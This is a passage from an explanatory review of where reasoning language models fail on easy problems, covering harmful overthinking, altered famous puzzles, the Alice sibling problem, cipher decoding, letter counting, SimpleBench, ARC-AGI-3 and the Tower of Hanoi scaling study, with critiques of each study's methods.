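Two solvers can fail on the same item for unrelated reasons. One may misread the question while the other understands it but makes an arithmetic error. The stories and everyday events have only two options per item, so two solvers who fail the same item give the same wrong answer whether or not they made the same mistake. Grid puzzles have a vast number of possible wrong answers, so comparing those answers can show whether the solvers made the same mistake.

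After removing misclicks, copies and blanks, LeGris and colleagues tried to recover the rule behind each remaining wrong grid. They started with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly and had a language model propose changes to a few of its lines. They ran each changed program and kept it only if it reproduced the wrong grid or, on larger grids, came within two cells of it. With 15 proposals per error, they found a matching program for 49% of the human errors and for 51% to 63% of the model errors, depending on the model configuration.

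In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. People's most common wrong answer fits a program that colours the rightmost shape red, a rule that works for the first two examples but not for the third. This error uses the right operation but the wrong feature to guide it. Such errors were the largest category for people (45%) and for every model configuration (43% to 64%). The programs that fit human and model errors also tended to be shorter than the correct ones, even after accounting for the method's tendency to shorten programs.

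To see whether any difference remained, LeGris and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to tell human errors from model errors. The classifiers used the operations that each wrong program added or removed compared with the correct one. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a model error as more model-like than a human error on the same puzzle. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The test covered 56 puzzles on which people and all four configurations had made errors.

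The classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.77 when telling human errors from those of GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort, which is less accurate than people. For the two configurations that were more accurate than people, they scored only 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing. The errors of the more accurate models were harder to tell from human ones, but the puzzles these models failed did not match the ones people failed any more closely.

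The classifier's failure to find a difference does not prove that none exists. It only counted operations, and its data included only the errors for which LeGris and colleagues had found a program. For the two stronger configurations, there were just 112 and 128 errors on the 56 puzzles. Some differences were still visible. Added arithmetic steps appeared in about 5% of human errors and 10% to 16% of model errors, while people more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step.

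Another weakness is that LeGris and colleagues used one version of Gemini to write programs for the human errors on these puzzles and a different version for the model errors, so the classifiers could have detected differences between the versions. That might inflate all the scores, but it would not easily explain why the scores fall as the models become more accurate.

The misleading names in the code study are a rougher test of whether people and models make the same mistake. The students scored 39% with meaningless names and 38% with misleading ones, while the strongest reasoning model in the study, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, fell from 64% to 52%. The few expert students did better with misleading names than with meaningless ones, which no model did. The misleading names therefore seem to have misled the model more than they misled people, even though its accuracy correlates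 with theirs.

Shared mistakes matter to a user even in questions about everyday events. Studdiford and Lupyan asked people what happens to a drink or dish on the table when Ali turns on the stove. For coffee, 79% correctly answered that it gets colder, but fewer than 1% did for stew, presumably because they pictured the stew on the stove. Participants in a second group who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again later, so inattention does not fully explain such errors.

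Gemma 4 12B was even more sensitive to such wording changes than people were, and its answers partly matched theirs, with a correlation of 0.40. When Studdiford and Lupyan switched off the parts of the model that respond most to which object a question mentions, its match with people fell sharply. Switching off the parts that respond to the structure of the situation had much less effect. This suggests that the object mentioned influences models' answers much as it influences people's, at least when the models answer without reasoning first.

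The stew question is one of the hardest in this section by error rate, but few people would rate it as hard. A model that gets it wrong would count as matching human difficulty. However, a user would have no reason to check the answer, and would probably make the same mistake if they did.

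## How extra reasoning spoils correct answers on easy problems

On questions about everyday events, reasoning models avoided many of the mistakes that people and ordinary language models made. But a model that keeps reasoning after it reaches the right answer can end on a wrong one. A user would have little reason to check the answer to an easy problem.

Researchers use "overthinking" both for extra reasoning that spoils a correct answer and for reasoning that continues after the model has solved the problem and only uses more compute. The wasteful kind is more common, but only harmful overthinking produces errors.

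### Wasted tokens

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) counted the solutions in each response from two early reasoning models with visible traces, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. Most responses contained two to four solutions, and one from QwQ contained 13. The models tended to produce more repeat solutions on easier test sets, and the repeats added little to accuracy.

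Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, tested 14 models on six sets of simple tasks, including school arithmetic, date calculations and finding a fact in a long text. Reasoning made the models five to twenty times slower. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3 models with more than roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters are almost equally accurate on simple tasks with reasoning switched on or off.

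Some of their results don't fit that claim. The table gives figures for the largest Qwen3 model, which has 235 billion parameters. GSM8K is a set of word problems that a bright middle-school student could solve.

| Problems | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Words without | Words with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 | 97.4% | 100% | 47 | 320 |
| Grade 3 | 89.0% | 96.8% | 60 | 430 |
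| Grade 5 | 76.0% | 90.4% | 127 | 702 |
| GSM8K | 74.8% | 91.5% | 118 | 1,022 |

The gap is small for first-graders' problems but reaches 17 points on GSM8K. Reasoning still helps on average in every row, so these results are not evidence that it does harm. On the simple questions in *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters scored 96% to 97% without reasoning, so reasoning could add about four points at most. On problems this easy, the usual drawback of extra reasoning is that it uses more tokens and time.

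Averages can hide losses. On the Korean exam, reasoning raised overall accuracy but spoiled a few right answers to easier questions. However, the KCSAT-ML researchers compared two separate responses to each question, so the longer response may never have contained the right answer in those cases.

### Forcing an answer at every step

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, found a way to locate the point at which a model loses a right answer. Their prefix method has four steps:

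1. The model answers a question as usual, and the researchers split its trace into steps at the line breaks.
2. They cut the trace after each step, and also before the first one. To each cut trace they add a fixed text that starts "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and leads into a final answer, which the model has to fill in.
3. A second model extracts this answer, and the researchers compare it with the official one.
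4. They record the first cut at which the answer is right, and whether it is still right after the full trace.

Suppose the correct answer is 6 and the forced answers are 5, 6, 6, 6 and 5. The model reached the correct answer after one step but ended with a wrong one, which counts as harmful overthinking. If the last answer had been 6, the later steps would have been verbose but not harmful. The harmful overthinking rate is the share of all questions on which the model has the right answer at some cut but ends with a wrong one.

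Caldarella and colleagues applied the method to five models that reason about images, on six benchmarks. The table shows the harmful overthinking rate on two of them.

| Model | AI2D (science diagrams) | MathVista (mathematics with images) |
|---|---|---|
| DualMind-VLM | 3.9% | 6.6% |
| MM-Eureka | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 6.0% | 11.0% |
| VL-Rethinker | 7.1% | 11.9% |
| R1-VL | 7.8% | 14.2% |

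The models were most accurate on AI2D, getting 80% to 84% right, and they lost right answers there at some of the lowest rates. Even so, between 23% and 43% of each model's wrong answers on AI2D came after it had reached a right one. The models lost right answers more often on harder material. Among text-only models, Qwen3 did so on 22% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and InternS1 on 20%. Both did so on a third of the 2025 AIME, although that exam has only 30 questions.

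Caldarella and colleagues also calculate how accurate the models would be if they stopped at the first right answer. Qwen3's score on GPQA would rise from 55.8% to 77.9%. This gain equals the harmful overthinking rate by definition, so it isn't a separate finding. Nobody could achieve it without already knowing the answers.

A more serious problem is that a forced answer can be right by luck. If a model favours three of four options at different points during a long trace, the right one will be among them three times in four, even if the model knows nothing about the subject. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where a lucky guess is far more likely. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. But the free-form questions may be harder, so the comparison doesn't show that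 the format causes the harm.

They also report that once a model has reached the right answer, the probability that it still holds that answer falls to about 0.2 after roughly 100 more steps. The average trace was about 17 steps long, so this figure describes a small group of very long traces, probably on questions that were hard for the model.

### Where the losses fall

The rates above suggest that reasoning spoils fewer answers on easy problems than on hard ones. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, which studies theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In the HiToM benchmark, several people enter a room, move an object between containers and leave one by one. An order-0 question asks where the object really is. An order-1 question asks where one person thinks it is. Each higher order adds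 another person's belief, up to order 4, which asks where one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks the object is.

A problem's order measures its size, not how many people fail it, but hardly anyone would struggle with order 0. The published accuracies and overlaps give the following counts for Qwen3-32B on four of the five orders, with 240 questions per order.

| Order | Right both ways | Right only without reasoning | Right only with reasoning |
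|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 233 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 135 | 16 | 51 |
| 2 | 87 | 44 | 57 |
| 4 | 58 | 39 | 49 |

At order 0, reasoning spoiled none of the 233 answers that the model got right without it. It spoiled about a tenth of such answers at order 1, a third at order 2 and 40% at order 4. At every order in the table, reasoning corrected more answers than it spoiled.

Other models did lose accuracy overall. On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest effort setting to 69.3% at its highest. The setting made almost no difference on two benchmarks with simpler questions about beliefs and feelings. DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training, at order 1 (76% against 65%) but far worse at order 4 (20% against 61%).

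Some of these failures may come from the limit on output length rather than from a model abandoning a right answer. Gong and colleagues limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever they could set a limit, which is roughly 8,000 characters at about four characters per token. R1's errors on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so many of its responses may have been cut off before they reached an answer. When the researchers stopped the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 48% to 71%. That intervention would help whether the model had been abandoning right answers or reaching the token limit before it answered.

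### How a model loses a right answer

Caldarella and colleagues examined 4,842 cases from the image benchmarks in which further reasoning spoiled a correct answer. They had another language model compare the last truncated trace that gave the correct answer with the full trace. Models misread the image or drew a conclusion that didn't follow more often than they miscalculated. Calculation errors were not the main cause for any model on any benchmark. In one example, a model correctly counted six bricks, then decided that two were missing on the right and changed its answer to five. In another, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if the gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, although it explained that the herring would increase.

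Rechecking gives a model more chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however" in the traces of a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They inserted one "wait" into each of 100 responses that had none. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold. One expression of doubt therefore makes others more likely, whether or not the answer is wrong.

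Hu and colleagues cite evidence that models' internal states carry information about whether an answer is right, but that models do not reliably use it to decide when to stop reasoning. Overthinking also often starts when a model's first, intuitive answer conflicts with its later reasoning. But other work in their survey found that rechecking rarely changes the first answer, which would explain why much overthinking is wasteful but little of it is harmful.

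A model may also start again with a different method. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide traces into smaller attempts, each with its own answer, and to label how each attempt related to earlier ones. In one common pattern, which they call the Explorer, the model can reach the right answer early and then try alternatives. Every new attempt is another chance to make a mistake. If each had a 1% chance of permanently replacing a right answer with a wrong one, ten attempts would turn almost 10% of right answers into wrong ones.

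Reasoning models can also have trouble with questions that lack a necessary premise, such as how far a train travels in three hours when its speed isn't given. The right response is to say that the speed is missing, which most people would notice at once. In their survey, Hu and colleagues describe work in which reasoning models also identified such gaps early, but then repeatedly questioned their own conclusions and speculated about what the user had meant. Training may contribute to this. The survey also cites findings that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to decline a question, even one that has no answer. A reward for matching a known answer does not train a model to point out that a question is faulty.

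Irrelevant detail can also cause a model to make mistakes. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) compares five answers to each question, sorted by length, with and without distracting text in the input. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. With misleading text that looked relevant, longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark tested. The distractors also made the answers longer.

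Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked more generally for tasks on which accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer, a pattern known as inverse scaling. They found little of it on existing benchmarks, even on tasks from an earlier contest that had collected cases where larger models do worse than smaller ones. Accuracy also stayed high on standard arithmetic. They therefore built five tasks to bring the effect out and added 15 related to safety. They examined Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 in detail. Their results show that inverse scaling exists, but not how often users would encounter it, because the tasks were designed to provoke it.

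### Why long traces and wrong answers go together

Long traces are more often wrong, but this alone doesn't show that length causes errors, because hard questions lead to both. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that two reasoning models changed approach more often on harder mathematics problems, which makes traces longer.

*Lost in the Noise* avoids this problem by comparing several answers to the same question, but the extra length could still be a result of a mistake rather than its cause. A model that takes a wrong turn may run into a contradiction, go back and try something else. Its answer will then be both longer and more likely to be wrong. This would also fit the finding in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* that models switch approach more often in wrong responses than in right ones.

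Ding and colleagues tested whether hesitation causes errors in their small model. Its wrong responses contained twice as many words like "wait" as its right ones, so they made the model much less likely to produce these words. Responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter, but accuracy barely changed at any of the five difficulty levels of MATH500, a set of competition problems. This means hesitation was mostly a symptom of errors, at least in this model. The share of failures that they attributed to excessive rechecking or running out of tokens fell from 86% to 37%. Since accuracy stayed about the same, most of the problems that no longer failed in these ways must have failed in some other way, or new failures must have replaced them.

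The experiments that varied o3's effort setting are also interventions, and in them more reasoning went with lower accuracy on HiToM. Longer reasoning can probably reduce accuracy on some tasks, but the observational correlation between long traces and errors exaggerates the effect.

### Training models to reason less on easy problems

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach models to match their reasoning to the problem. They first had DeepSeek-V3 answer every training question and computed a difficulty score from the length of its answer, with a small addition if the answer was wrong. This is difficulty for a model, not for people. During training, a response that gave an answer then earned

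reward = score − min(0.5, tokens / 9,000) × (difficulty + 0.8)

where the score is 1 for a right answer and −0.2 for a wrong one, and difficulty lies between 0.2 and 1.8. A right answer of 3,000 tokens earns 0.67 on the easiest questions and 0.13 on the hardest. As published, the formula therefore penalises length more heavily on hard questions, although the stated aim is to shorten reasoning on simple tasks and preserve it on complex ones.

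The method still cut the average GSM8K response of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 67%, from 1,097 tokens to 363, while accuracy went from 94.6% to 94.3%. On the AIME, responses became only 20% shorter. Responses to the easy GSM8K problems probably had more to cut, since the formula itself pushes toward larger cuts on hard problems.

When Wan and colleagues shortened the reasoning on GSM8K by two thirds, accuracy did not rise. Either long reasoning had been spoiling few correct answers, or the shorter traces lost about as many as they saved. Wan and colleagues measured accuracy, length and how early the right answer first appeared, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Accuracy did rise on the AIME, from 27% to 43%, but they capped the context at about 8,000 tokens. The original model used 7,442 on average, so it probably often ran out of space before answering.

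Caldarella and colleagues also tried to reduce the harm without training, by stopping a model once its forced answer had stayed the same for several steps. Stopping after five steps without a change cut the length of traces by about half but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. They report that harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, but their definition doesn't allow so large a rise if the shortened traces are the beginnings of the full ones, because cutting a trace can't add right answers to its earlier steps. The drop in accuracy is more reliable evidence that stopping early doesn't solve the problem.

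The best evidence that training can help comes from DualMind-VLM, whose developers trained it to choose whether to reason at all. Its average harmful overthinking rate was 8.6%, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker, whose training encourages reasoning. The two models differ in other ways too. On AI2D, their harmful overthinking rates were 3.9% and 7.1%, but their final accuracy was almost the same, at 83.3% and 83.6%. DualMind-VLM lost fewer right answers partly because it reached fewer. It had a right answer at some point on 87.2% of the AI2D questions, compared with 90.7% for VL-Rethinker.

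## Failures on problems that people find trivial

Extra reasoning seldom turns a right answer to an easy problem into a wrong one, but a reasoning model can fail to reach the right answer at all. Researchers have found such failures on altered puzzles, family riddles, simple ciphers and letter counts. The failures have several causes, and some are much more likely than others to affect an ordinary user.

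### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) presents 97 "unpuzzles", each made by changing a well-known puzzle as little as possible so that the answer becomes obvious. In one of the original puzzles, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can all of them end up the same colour?

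The chameleons can't all become the same colour, and proving this takes some insight. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For every chameleon to become maroon, the purple and yellow counts must both reach 0, so the difference between them must be a multiple of 3 at the start. The same applies to the other pairs, but the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3.

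The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the 15 purple and 15 yellow ones can simply pair off, which leaves 47 maroon ones. o1 correctly answered yes, but it adapted the proof for the original puzzle and never found the pairing. Its reasoning was incomplete because it showed only that nothing rules out an all-maroon island.

More often, the old solution led to a wrong answer. Four annotators graded the answers by hand.

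| Model | Original puzzles | Unpuzzles | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 27.8 |

The six models without reasoning training did worse on the unpuzzles, scoring between 17.5% and 48.5%. The annotators also found assumptions or steps carried over from the original puzzle in 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers and 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36. In about 20 cases per model, the solution was nearly identical to that of the original puzzle.

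To test whether the models could handle the same logic in unfamiliar wording, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the unpuzzles to new settings, turning the chameleons, for example, into fans of three football clubs. Scores rose from 50% to 59% for o1, from 55% to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 67% to 73% for R1 and from 75% to 80% for o3. Familiar wording therefore lowers scores, but the gain from changing it was only three to seven problems per model, and o1 still missed 41% of the rewritten ones. Either the new versions still resembled the famous puzzles closely enough to bring out the old solutions, or some of the problems are less trivial than the researchers intended, since the football version would probably make many people stop and think.

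### Changes that should not matter

An unpuzzle changes the original puzzle's answer. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) studied changes that don't affect how the problem is solved. Their "Alice in Wonderland" problem gives the number of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. Whatever numbers are given, the answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is also his sister. If she has three brothers and six sisters, for example, the answer is seven.

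Changing the numbers in the problem should make no difference, but GPT-4, which has no reasoning training, was right almost every time with one set of numbers and almost never with another. Nezhurina and colleagues ran each version at least 30 times. The standard error of a score from 30 runs is at most about 9 percentage points, so chance can't explain a difference of nearly 100 points.

They then kept the first sentence and asked easier questions: how many brothers Alice's sister has (three, in the example), how many siblings Alice has (nine), and how many girls there are (seven). Models that had failed the original problem mostly got these right, whatever the numbers. Counting the girls requires the same addition as the original problem and the same knowledge that Alice is a girl, so the difficulty must lie in taking the brother's perspective.

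The original problem has been public since May 2024, so later models may have learned it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, answered it almost perfectly but did badly on a close variant with both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues therefore tested reasoning models on newer versions, one with male and female friends instead of siblings and two with longer chains of relatives or colleagues. Averaged over these three problems, most of the larger open reasoning models scored between 30% and 60%, while even the largest ordinary models scored below 20%.

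The table compares four reasoning models' scores on the friends problem with their scores on the 2024 AIME. The last two models learned from other models' reasoning traces.

| Model | 2024 AIME | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |

The accuracy of R1 and the other open reasoning models still varied strongly between the six sets of numbers for the friends problem. The closed models o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% and varied only a little, though Nezhurina and colleagues can't rule out that similar problems were in the models' training data.

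Nezhurina and colleagues consider the original problem easy for adults and arguably for children, but their main text gives no human error rate. A person in a hurry might well forget to count Alice. It would be strange, though, for a person to count her when there are six sisters and forget her when there are four, as models can. A model's right answer to one version of a problem is therefore weak evidence that it will get the next version right.

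### Unlikely correct answers

Next-token prediction favours the kind of text people usually write. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this preference persisted in o1-preview. One task was to decode shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

Suppose the shift is 13 places and the message reads "fgnl urer". Moving each letter back by 13 gives "stay here". The message "fgnl ureo" takes exactly the same steps but gives "stay herb", which hardly anyone would write. A model that leans towards likely text may get the first seven letters right and then finish with "here" in both cases. (These two messages are invented for illustration.)

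o1-preview decoded 92% of the messages correctly when the answer was among the most probable pieces of text and 47% when it was among the least probable. It also did better on probable answers in three other tasks: decoding Pig Latin, swapping certain words with the ones before them, and reversing a list of words. In all four, it tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

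How common the task was also affected the model's accuracy. It sorted ordinary lists about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. When every word began with "i", which makes sorting harder, it did clearly better in alphabetical order. It decoded the popular 13-place cipher and a rare 12-place one about equally well when the messages were probable, but did worse on the rare one when the messages were less probable. This weakness can therefore go unnoticed when the items are easy and accuracy is high.

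McCoy and colleagues suggest that the preference could affect each step as the model writes its trace, or the choice between several lines of reasoning if the model favours the one that ends in a more plausible answer. They compared o1-preview only with other models, so they did not establish how much people would have the same problem, though a person who guesses the end of a word would also get "stay herb" wrong.

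Their results are now two years old, and Malek and colleagues provide later but less direct evidence from a task in which models had to pick the negation of a logical formula from four options. On the most deeply nested formulas, R1's accuracy fell from 82% to 68% when the names in the formula were random 20-character strings instead of single letters, and o1's fell from 75% to 62%. Long random strings are rare in training text, but they are also harder for both people and models to copy accurately, so this isn't a clean test of the effect of probability.

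### Counting letters and other tedious tasks

People can count the r's in "strawberry" by looking at its letters, but a language model receives the word as tokens. These might be "straw" and "berry", in which case the model has to have learned how each is spelled. A reasoning model can get around this by writing out the letters one at a time in its trace and then counting them. Tokenization may also have caused o1-preview's mistake with "myyum".

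Malek and colleagues had models count a single letter in whole paragraphs. o1 succeeded on every paragraph, but R1 succeeded on only 5% of the shorter ones and none of the longer ones. R1 could usually count how often a single word occurred, and the researchers attribute this difference between letters and words to tokenization. That is probably part of the reason, but a letter also occurs far more often than most words, so there is more to count. Models that reason about images also make perceptual errors, as in the example of the six bricks.

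Malek and colleagues used programs to generate problems for several tasks, including letter counting, with 20 random problems at each setting. The table shows an easier and a harder setting for o1 and R1, two of the three reasoning models they tested on these tasks. Except in the logic task, the scores are pass@5, which normally counts a problem as solved if at least one of five attempts is right.

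| Task | Easier setting | o1 | R1 | Harder setting | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count words | One word, short paragraph | 100% | 95% | Six words, longer paragraph | 95% | 35% |
| Count a letter | Short paragraph | 100% | 5% | Longer paragraph | 100% | 0% |
| Find the values that make a logical formula true | Nesting depth 4 | 100% | 100% | Nesting depth 12 | 35% | 35% |
| Proof-tree word problem | One irrelevant person | 50% | 75% | Six irrelevant people, 60 irrelevant sentences | 30% | 35% |
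| Plan a trip within a budget | Visit 5 of 10 cities | 100% | 90% | Visit 8 of 20 cities | 75% | 5% |

A proof-tree problem links many small facts, such as "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob", and the solver must derive one from another to reach the answer. The harder version in the table only adds irrelevant people and sentences, but R1's score falls by more than half.

Malek and colleagues describe these tasks as easy but tedious for people. That description fits counting words, but it fits less well for a formula nested twelve levels deep, which can have thousands of parts, or for planning a tour of eight cities with a choice of transport and a spending limit. Much of the decline in performance is associated with longer tasks, and many people would also fail if they had to do the work in their heads.

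R1 picked the right negation for only 15% of the shallowest formulas, which should be the easiest, but for 68% to 82% of the deepest. Guessing would have scored 25%. R1's score on the shallowest formulas was the same for all three kinds of names, which may mean that the researchers' program misread its answers rather than that R1 was unable to solve the problems.

### SimpleBench and ARC-AGI-3

The models discussed so far in this section date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. Two benchmarks with human baselines provide more recent results.

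SimpleBench consists of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions, with six options each. *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that nine people without special expertise averaged 83.7%. On a November 2025 version of the leaderboard, o1-preview scored 41.7%, GPT-5.1 scored 53.2% and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 76.4%. GPT-5.1 had done far better on the Korean exam, so its strength in school mathematics didn't carry over to these questions.

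As of June 2026, people still ranked above every model on SimpleBench. The leading model, Claude Fable, had scored 81.9%, according to Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark records in a newsletter. Models may have overtaken people since then. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a browser company, lists 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.6% for GPT-6 Astra on 8 September, but Tabbit marks these figures as unverified, so they are weak evidence.

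The human figure is too imprecise to settle the matter. Tabbit reports that the nine participants each answered 25 questions, for a total of 225 answers. Even if all nine were equally able, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 5 percentage points. The participants also got about one question in six wrong, so the set as a whole is not trivial for people.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to figure out the goal and how the game works, and the score depends on both success and the number of actions taken. Soon after the launch, the best models scored far below people. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

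ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long histories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the 99.9% to claim that the model "saturates" the benchmark, while ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies.

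Since the model is the same, most of the missing 37 points are probably due to what it failed to retain from earlier turns, not an inability to work out the games. People also keep their train of thought between moves, so the Provider Adapter may match human conditions more closely. The effort setting mattered far more with the Standard harness, where Astra scored 35.2% without reasoning, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

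ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games, but most people wouldn't call them trivial. It compared Astra's action count with the median among players who completed each level, which suggests that some players didn't. About 500 members of the public took part, and a typical session covered nine games in 90 minutes, or ten minutes a game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels.

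### Selected questions and ordinary ones

According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the benchmark's questions were meant to be easy for people and hard for the models of the time. A score on such a set can't show how often a model fails on easy questions in general. Suppose a model gets 1% of easy questions wrong. If a benchmark writer tests it on 20,000 easy questions and keeps only the 200 it fails, the model will score close to 0% on the finished benchmark, although it answers 99% of easy questions correctly.

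Building a benchmark from questions that a current model fails can also exaggerate progress. Suppose the next model also gets 1% of easy questions wrong, but its errors are independent of the old model's. It will score about 99% on the benchmark, while users encounter as many errors as before. In practice, models share many of their errors, so the jump would be smaller. Still, a rising score on a fixed set of questions isn't enough to show that models fail on fewer easy questions overall, because they may now fail on different ones.

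Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the Alice problem are a small, documented case of failures moving from one version of a problem to another. Nezhurina and colleagues reproduced the pattern by training a small Llama model on examples of the original problem. The model's accuracy on that problem rose from near zero to near perfect, but it still did poorly on the variant with Alice and Bob.

The gains on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to explain this way, because the games used for scoring are not fully public and the player has to discover their rules by playing. Astra's result therefore suggests that models have become better at handling unfamiliar problems. However, ARC Prize designs its benchmarks to measure what people can do and AI systems can't yet, and it is already considering what the next one should test. As long as any such gap remains, there will be a new benchmark with low scores, regardless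 of whether errors in ordinary use become rarer. Writing new unpuzzles after a model's release would be a better way to check whether the older failures persist.

Qwen3's error rates give a rough idea of how much the selection of questions matters. The largest Qwen3 model got 69% of SimpleBench wrong. On the simple questions in *OptimalThinkingBench*, which were not chosen to mislead models, Qwen3 models of up to that size got only 3% to 4% wrong, even without reasoning. The error rate on SimpleBench is about twenty times as high, but the two sets also contain different kinds of questions, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

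Malek and colleagues built the unpuzzles by a recipe and did not select them for model failures, so R1's 40% error rate may be a fair estimate for altered famous puzzles. The unpuzzles have a different problem, which is that few users ever type one in. The closest everyday equivalent is probably a standard task with one unusual condition, such as a common programming exercise with a changed requirement. If a model gives the standard solution to such a task, the user may not notice the error, because that solution is usually right.

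## Accuracy collapse in scaled-up puzzles and the dispute over it

While the unpuzzles made famous puzzles easier, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) took puzzles with simple rules and enlarged them until every model failed. The researchers, all at Apple, released the paper in June and later revised it. It drew newspaper coverage and several published replies. If reasoning models do fail suddenly beyond a certain puzzle size, a user would want to know what that size is and whether a person would also struggle there.

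### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee and colleagues distrusted mathematics exams because models may have seen the problems in training. Their models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people had scored higher in 2025. They therefore chose four puzzles in which they could raise a size setting, N, without changing the rules:

- Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves.
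- In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers in a line swap sides. They move forward only, by sliding into the single empty space or jumping over one checker of the other colour. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross in a boat with two seats for up to three pairs and three seats for more. An actor may not be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
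- In Blocks World, the player rearranges N blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. It could not run code and had to write out every move. A simulator then carried out the moves, and a single illegal move failed the whole attempt. The main comparison paired reasoning models with close counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

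### Where accuracy collapses

Shojaee and colleagues describe three regimes. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero, though the reasoning models reached zero at somewhat larger sizes.

| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
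| Hanoi, 5 disks | 31 | Claude with thinking was almost always right |
| Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | R1 was right 18% of the time, and never at 9 disks |
| Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 | Claude with thinking often made its first error around move 100 |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 11 | Claude with thinking failed, typically around move 4 |
| Blocks World, 4 blocks | 7 | R1 was right 44% of the time, and never at 30 blocks |

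Zero successes in 25 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11%, at the 95% confidence level. A "complete collapse" in this study therefore means success is rare, but not necessarily impossible.

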